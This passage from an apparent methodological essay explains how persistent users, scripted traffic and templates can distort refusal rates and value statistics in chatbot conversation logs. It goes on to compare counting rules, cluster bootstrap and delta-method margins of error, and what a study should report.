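The calculation treats 40 conversations from one person as if they came from 40 people. In an invented log of 300,000 conversations, 3,000 involve a certain task and 1,500 express a certain value. If the two are unrelated, about 15 conversations should have both. If one user's repeated request accounts for 40 more conversations with both, and the totals stay the same, the observed number is 55 and the residual is 10.4. Only 17 extra conversations would have been enough to push the residual past 4.33. The association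 is real in the log, but it may reflect one person's habit.

A standard remedy from survey statistics, proposed by J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott, is to divide the chi-square statistic by the average factor by which dependence inflates the variance. Residuals are on the scale of the square root of chi-square, so they shrink by the square root of that factor. With an assumed inflation factor of 10, the residual of 24.55 falls to 7.8. Equivalently, one can keep the original residuals and raise the threshold from 4.33 to 13.7.

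"Historical accuracy" still passes comfortably, and would until the inflation reached 32. The link between users who value "efficiency" and answers that express it has a residual of 271, which is too large for any plausible correction to remove. Associations with residuals between 4.33 and about 14, which the paper presents as significant, might not remain so after correction.

It is not known whether a tenfold increase in variance is realistic for Claude.ai. Under Kish's formula, the variance would increase that much if, for example, users had a size-weighted average of 19 sampled conversations each and conversations from the same user had a correlation of 0.5. That seems high for a thin sample from a large service, at least for everyday tasks. In Kireyev's WildChat samples, grouping by address multiplied the variance by a factor of about 1.4 to 43. He was estimating how refusals affect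 whether people continue, so these factors don't carry over directly, but they show that the increase can vary widely within one log.

Using a single correction factor for the whole table is also crude. If people who seek forbidden content repeat themselves more than people who ask about history, the cells that link "ethical boundaries" to requests for forbidden content need a larger correction than the others. The residuals would then overstate the certainty of those links the most, although the links make sense and would probably remain after the correction.

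### Apparent distress and persistent users

Anthropic has reported another behaviour that may depend on persistent users. When it gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 had shown a pattern of apparent distress with real users who sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, the model also tended to end harmful exchanges when it could. The Independent quotes the company as saying that these behaviours arose mainly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

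If someone measured apparent distress as a share of conversations, a few persistent users could account for many of the cases, as they can with refusals. The model's new ability to end conversations could add to the count, because a user who is cut off may open another conversation and carry on, so that one long exchange is logged as several.

Such a count would be a poor guide to ordinary users. But if the episodes matter for the model's own sake, 50 episodes from one person matter as much as 50 from different people.

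## Counting rules that limit the influence of a few users

The counting rule determines whether 50 episodes from one person count 50 times or once. Researchers can use several rules to limit the influence of a few users, but each measures something slightly different.

### What each rule estimates and discards

The most drastic rule keeps one randomly chosen conversation per user. On average it gives the per-user rate, because each user's chance of contributing a refusal equals that user's own refusal rate. In the invented log of 1,000 users, where 20 people had 8,000 of the 9,960 conversations, the rule discards 90% of the data. It leaves about 12 refusals, and a second draw could easily give 9 or 15. The choice has to be random because keeping each user's first conversation would show how newcomers behave, and they often begin with a greeting or a test.

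Averaging each user's share of refused conversations also gives the per-user rate, 1.18% for the invented log, but uses every conversation. When Hicke and Tomlinson compared Copilot users with different activity levels, they first averaged each user's conversations within each day, then averaged that user's days, and then averaged across users. Suppose the model refuses a user's only conversation on Monday and answers all nine on Tuesday. The user's share of refusals is 10%, but the average of the two daily shares is 50%. Averaging by day first keeps one busy day from dominating a user's figure, but it gives Monday's conversation nine times the weight of each of Tuesday's.

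A cap keeps at most a fixed number of randomly chosen conversations from each user. With a cap of 10, the invented log shrinks to 2,160 conversations with about 39.6 refusals, a rate of 1.83%. The rate depends heavily on the cap. It is 1.18% with a cap of 2, 4.04% with 50 and 6.59% with 161. Capping makes the rate depend less on a few people, and the cap of 10 raises the effective number of users from 31 to 788. However, a capped rate describes neither the traffic nor the average user.

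A counting rule can also exclude heavy users entirely instead of trimming their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded every address with more than 161 conversations. In the invented log, that rule would remove all 20 heavy users and give a rate of 1%.

Removing templates is meant to estimate the rate among requests that people wrote themselves. It also discards genuine requests that people pasted, and it can discard heavy users by accident. If each of the 20 heavy users had opened all 400 of their conversations with the same long passage, a rule that removes conversations whose opening is shared by at least 100 conversations would remove all 8,000. A milder rule would keep one copy of each template per user.

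Researchers can separate adversarial requests without discarding any data if they report results for both groups. Suppose 600 conversations in the invented log contain adversarial requests and the model refuses 500 of them. The refusal rate is 83% for those conversations and 3.4% for the rest. Since the adversarial conversations make up 6% of the log, a reader can combine the two rates to recover the overall 8.23%. The researcher has to sort the requests without looking at the answers. Otherwise, a request may be counted as adversarial because the model refused it, which would guarantee a low refusal rate among the rest.

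### A script with 5,000 addresses

Now suppose a program sends 5,000 conversations to the same chatbot, all built from one template and each from a new address, and the model never refuses them.

| Counting rule | Original log | With the script | Script's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation counts | 8.23% | 5.48% | 33% |
| At most 10 conversations per user | 1.83% | 0.55% | 70% |
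| Every user counts equally | 1.18% | 0.20% | 83% |

The script accounts for a third of the conversations but most of the weight under both rules that limit heavy users. A cap can't reduce its contribution, because the script sends only one conversation from each address. The cap removes conversations only from the 20 heavy users, which increases the script's share of those that remain. If the model had refused all 5,000 scripted requests, the per-user refusal rate would have been 83.5%.

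Removing the template before applying the other rules restores the original figures. The order also affects whether templates are detected. Suppose 50 addresses each send another template ten times, and the minimum for detection is 100 copies. The 500 copies exceed that minimum, but if the researcher has already kept only one conversation per address, just 50 remain and the template is missed.

Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same state that sent very similar prompts, which can also help. If the 5,000 addresses were spread over 50 states, they would become 50 users and the per-user rate would be 1.12%. Neither remedy would work against a script that varied its wording enough.

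### Margins of error that treat users as the unit

A margin of error should show how much a rate might change with a different set of similar users. The cluster bootstrap estimates this by resampling whole users:

1. For each user, record the number of conversations, N, and the number with a refusal, S.
2. Draw as many users as the log contains, at random and with replacement. Some users will appear several times and others not at all. Each time a user appears, include all of that user's conversations.
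3. Divide the total refusals in the new set by its total conversations. For the per-user rate, average S/N instead.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The delta method replaces the resampling with a formula. Companies use it in online experiments, where they assign users to different versions of a website but often measure rates over smaller units, such as clicks per page view. Because one person's page views aren't independent, *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) rewrites the click rate as clicks per user divided by page views per user. A refusal rate has the same form, with refusals in place of clicks and conversations in place of page views.

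The independent unit can also be larger than a user. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) describes an experiment that assigns whole contracts, each covering several users. It treats revenue per user as the ratio of two averages taken over contracts. Likewise, if one operator controls 5,000 addresses, a researcher who can identify the operator should resample or remove the addresses together.

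For a log with K users, Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the variance of such a ratio. In the notation used here, it is

Var(R) ≈ (σ_S² − 2Rσ_SN + R²σ_N²) / (K × N̄²)

R is the per-conversation rate, N̄ is the average number of conversations per user, σ_S² and σ_N² are the variances of S and N across users, and σ_SN is their covariance. The calculation takes four steps:

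1. Calculate R by dividing all refusals by all conversations.
2. For each user, calculate d = S − R × N, which is how many more refusals the user had than the overall rate would predict.
3. Square every d, add the squares and take the square root of the sum.
4. Divide by the total number of conversations to get the standard error, and multiply by 1.96 for a 95% margin.

If the model refused exactly 40 of each heavy user's 400 conversations, the delta method gives a margin of plus or minus 0.64 percentage points for the invented log, slightly more than the 0.54 points from treating conversations as independent. If the model instead refused every conversation from two of the heavy users and none from the other 18, the margin grows to 10.6 points.

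A simulation by Deng and colleagues shows that treating grouped observations as independent can understate the standard error. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 1,000 groups of very different sizes, in which larger groups had higher rates. The true standard error of the overall rate was 0.00895. Treating the observations as independent gave 0.00522 on average, while the delta method gave 0.00908. A mixed-effects model estimated the rate as 0.547, which matched neither the true rate over all observations (0.667) nor the average with each group counting equally (just under 0.5).

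Deng and colleagues also recommend making groups similar in size, because differences in size increase the variance. A cap makes the sizes more similar. In the example with two users whom the model always refuses, a cap of 10 reduces the margin from 10.6 points to 1.3, but it also changes the rate being estimated.

### When one user dominates

Both methods work poorly if the result depends on one person. In another invented log, 999 users have two conversations each and a refusal rate of 1%. One more user has 2,000 conversations, and the model refuses half of them. The per-conversation refusal rate is 25.5%, but it would be 1% without that user.

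In the cluster bootstrap, about 37% of the resampled sets omit the dominant user and have rates close to 1%. Another 37% include the user once and have rates around 25.5%. The rest include the user at least twice and have rates of about 34% or more. The 95% range runs from about 1% to 38%, but almost no set has a rate between 3% and 24%. The delta method gives a range of 1.5% to 49.5% and assumes a bell curve, in which values near the middle are the most likely. With the two always-refused users in the original log, its lower limit is below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

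These wide ranges correctly indicate that the figure is unstable, but they can't show how other people as active as the dominant user would behave, because the log contains only one such person. A log that happened to include nobody that active would give a narrow range, with no sign of the instability. The delta method also assumes that the number of conversations per user has a finite variance, which a pure power law may not have.

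The published tests of the delta method don't cover data dominated by one user. In the simulation by Deng and colleagues, even the largest groups averaged 30 observations out of about 8,000. They tested the bootstrap only on the 95th percentile of a measurement, not on a rate. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so in 86% to 90% of runs with 100 users, and in 94% to 95% with 1,000. When one user dominates, giving the rate with and without that user is more informative than relying on either interval.

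### Objections to leaving traffic out

Removing heavy users can discard the behaviour a researcher wants to understand. Gupta and colleagues identified "infinite story demanders", who request the same story for long periods, and "story cyclers", who repeat one story for a while and then move on. Keeping only one conversation per user would hide both patterns.

Harm may also be concentrated among heavy users. In a trial by Phang and colleagues, 981 people completed 28 days in which they were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and some used it for far longer. The tenths of participants with the longest total use showed statistically significant decreases in socialising and increases in emotional dependence. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that the extra use caused the changes. But an average that counts every participant equally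 could easily hide a problem that mainly affects the most active tenth.

A similar objection applies to removing adversarial requests. Claude states its values most openly when it resists a user, so a study that drops these conversations loses much of its direct evidence about boundaries and the clearest cases in which the model's values differ from the user's. Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive conversations where the user displayed a value, but in only 1.2% of those with strong resistance. Someone who saw only the supportive conversations might conclude that Claude adapts its values to whoever is talking. Reporting adversarial requests separately keeps this evidence without letting a few persistent people skew the overall average.

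Privacy is a harder problem, because calculating a per-user rate requires linking each person's conversations, and the linked record reveals more than any single conversation. Companies can limit this risk by publishing only totals. Phang and colleagues tied conversations to internal user identifiers but stored only the classifiers' labels for their study. Hicke and Tomlinson worked with anonymised identifiers and reported only averages over more than 200 people. Clio already has to count distinct accounts to enforce its minimums, so Anthropic could probably calculate per-user rates inside the system without showing researchers any account. Even a total can reveal something if it describes one person, so the share held by the top 1% of users is safer to publish than the share held by the most active user.

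### A missing cluster whose conversations still count

The minimum number of accounts per cluster can make a heavy user's influence harder to see. Suppose a sample has 100,000 conversations and the model refuses 3,000 of them. One account sent 1,000 of the refused requests, all nearly identical, and they form their own cluster. Under the rule that Tamkin and colleagues describe, that cluster is left out of the published list. If the company also publishes a refusal rate based on a yes-or-no question about each conversation, the rate is still 3%, but it would be about 2% without that account. Readers would see the higher rate but not the cluster that contains a third of the refusals.

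If the company drops a cluster containing 1% of the sample but still reports topics as shares of the whole sample, the remaining percentages add up to 99%, which hints that something was left out. Recalculating the percentages without that cluster brings the total to 100%, so readers can no longer tell from the total that anything is missing.

*Values in the Wild* is a real example of the two steps. Huang and colleagues removed features found in only one or a few conversations, but reported the frequency of common values as a share of all 308,210 subjective conversations. A conversation whose unusual value was removed from the published list could therefore still count towards "helpfulness" and remain in the denominator for every other value.

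### What a study should report

A reader needs enough information to judge how far a few users or a script could have moved the result. For the invented log with the 5,000 scripted conversations, a short table would be enough:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Size | 14,960 conversations from 6,000 addresses |
| Duplicate share | 33% of conversations use one template |
| Per-conversation refusal rate | 5.48% with the template, 8.23% without it |
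| Per-user refusal rate | 0.20% with the template, 1.18% without it |
| Top users' share, without the template | The most active 2% have 80% of conversations and 98% of refusals |
| Exclusions | 5,000 conversations and the same number of addresses, removed before any other rule |

A large gap between the per-conversation rate and the per-user rate means that heavy users differ from everyone else. The top users' share of refusals matters as much as their share of conversations, because the people who produce most of the traffic may account for few of the refusals. Both rates need margins of error based on users. Researchers who sample the log to estimate the per-user rate should draw users first, because a random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users.

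The share of duplicates depends on the rule for matching text, so a study has to state that rule. Hicke and Tomlinson stated theirs for WildChat-4.8M and also published versions of their results with the templated conversations removed.

The list of exclusions should include anything the company removed before the researchers received the data, such as banned accounts, blocked messages and deleted conversations. Each entry needs a count, and ideally a refusal rate, because removing 1% of conversations could remove a third of the refusals. If privacy rules prevent a per-user calculation, the study can still publish the per-conversation rate, but should describe it as a share of conversations and not claim to show how many people the model refuses.
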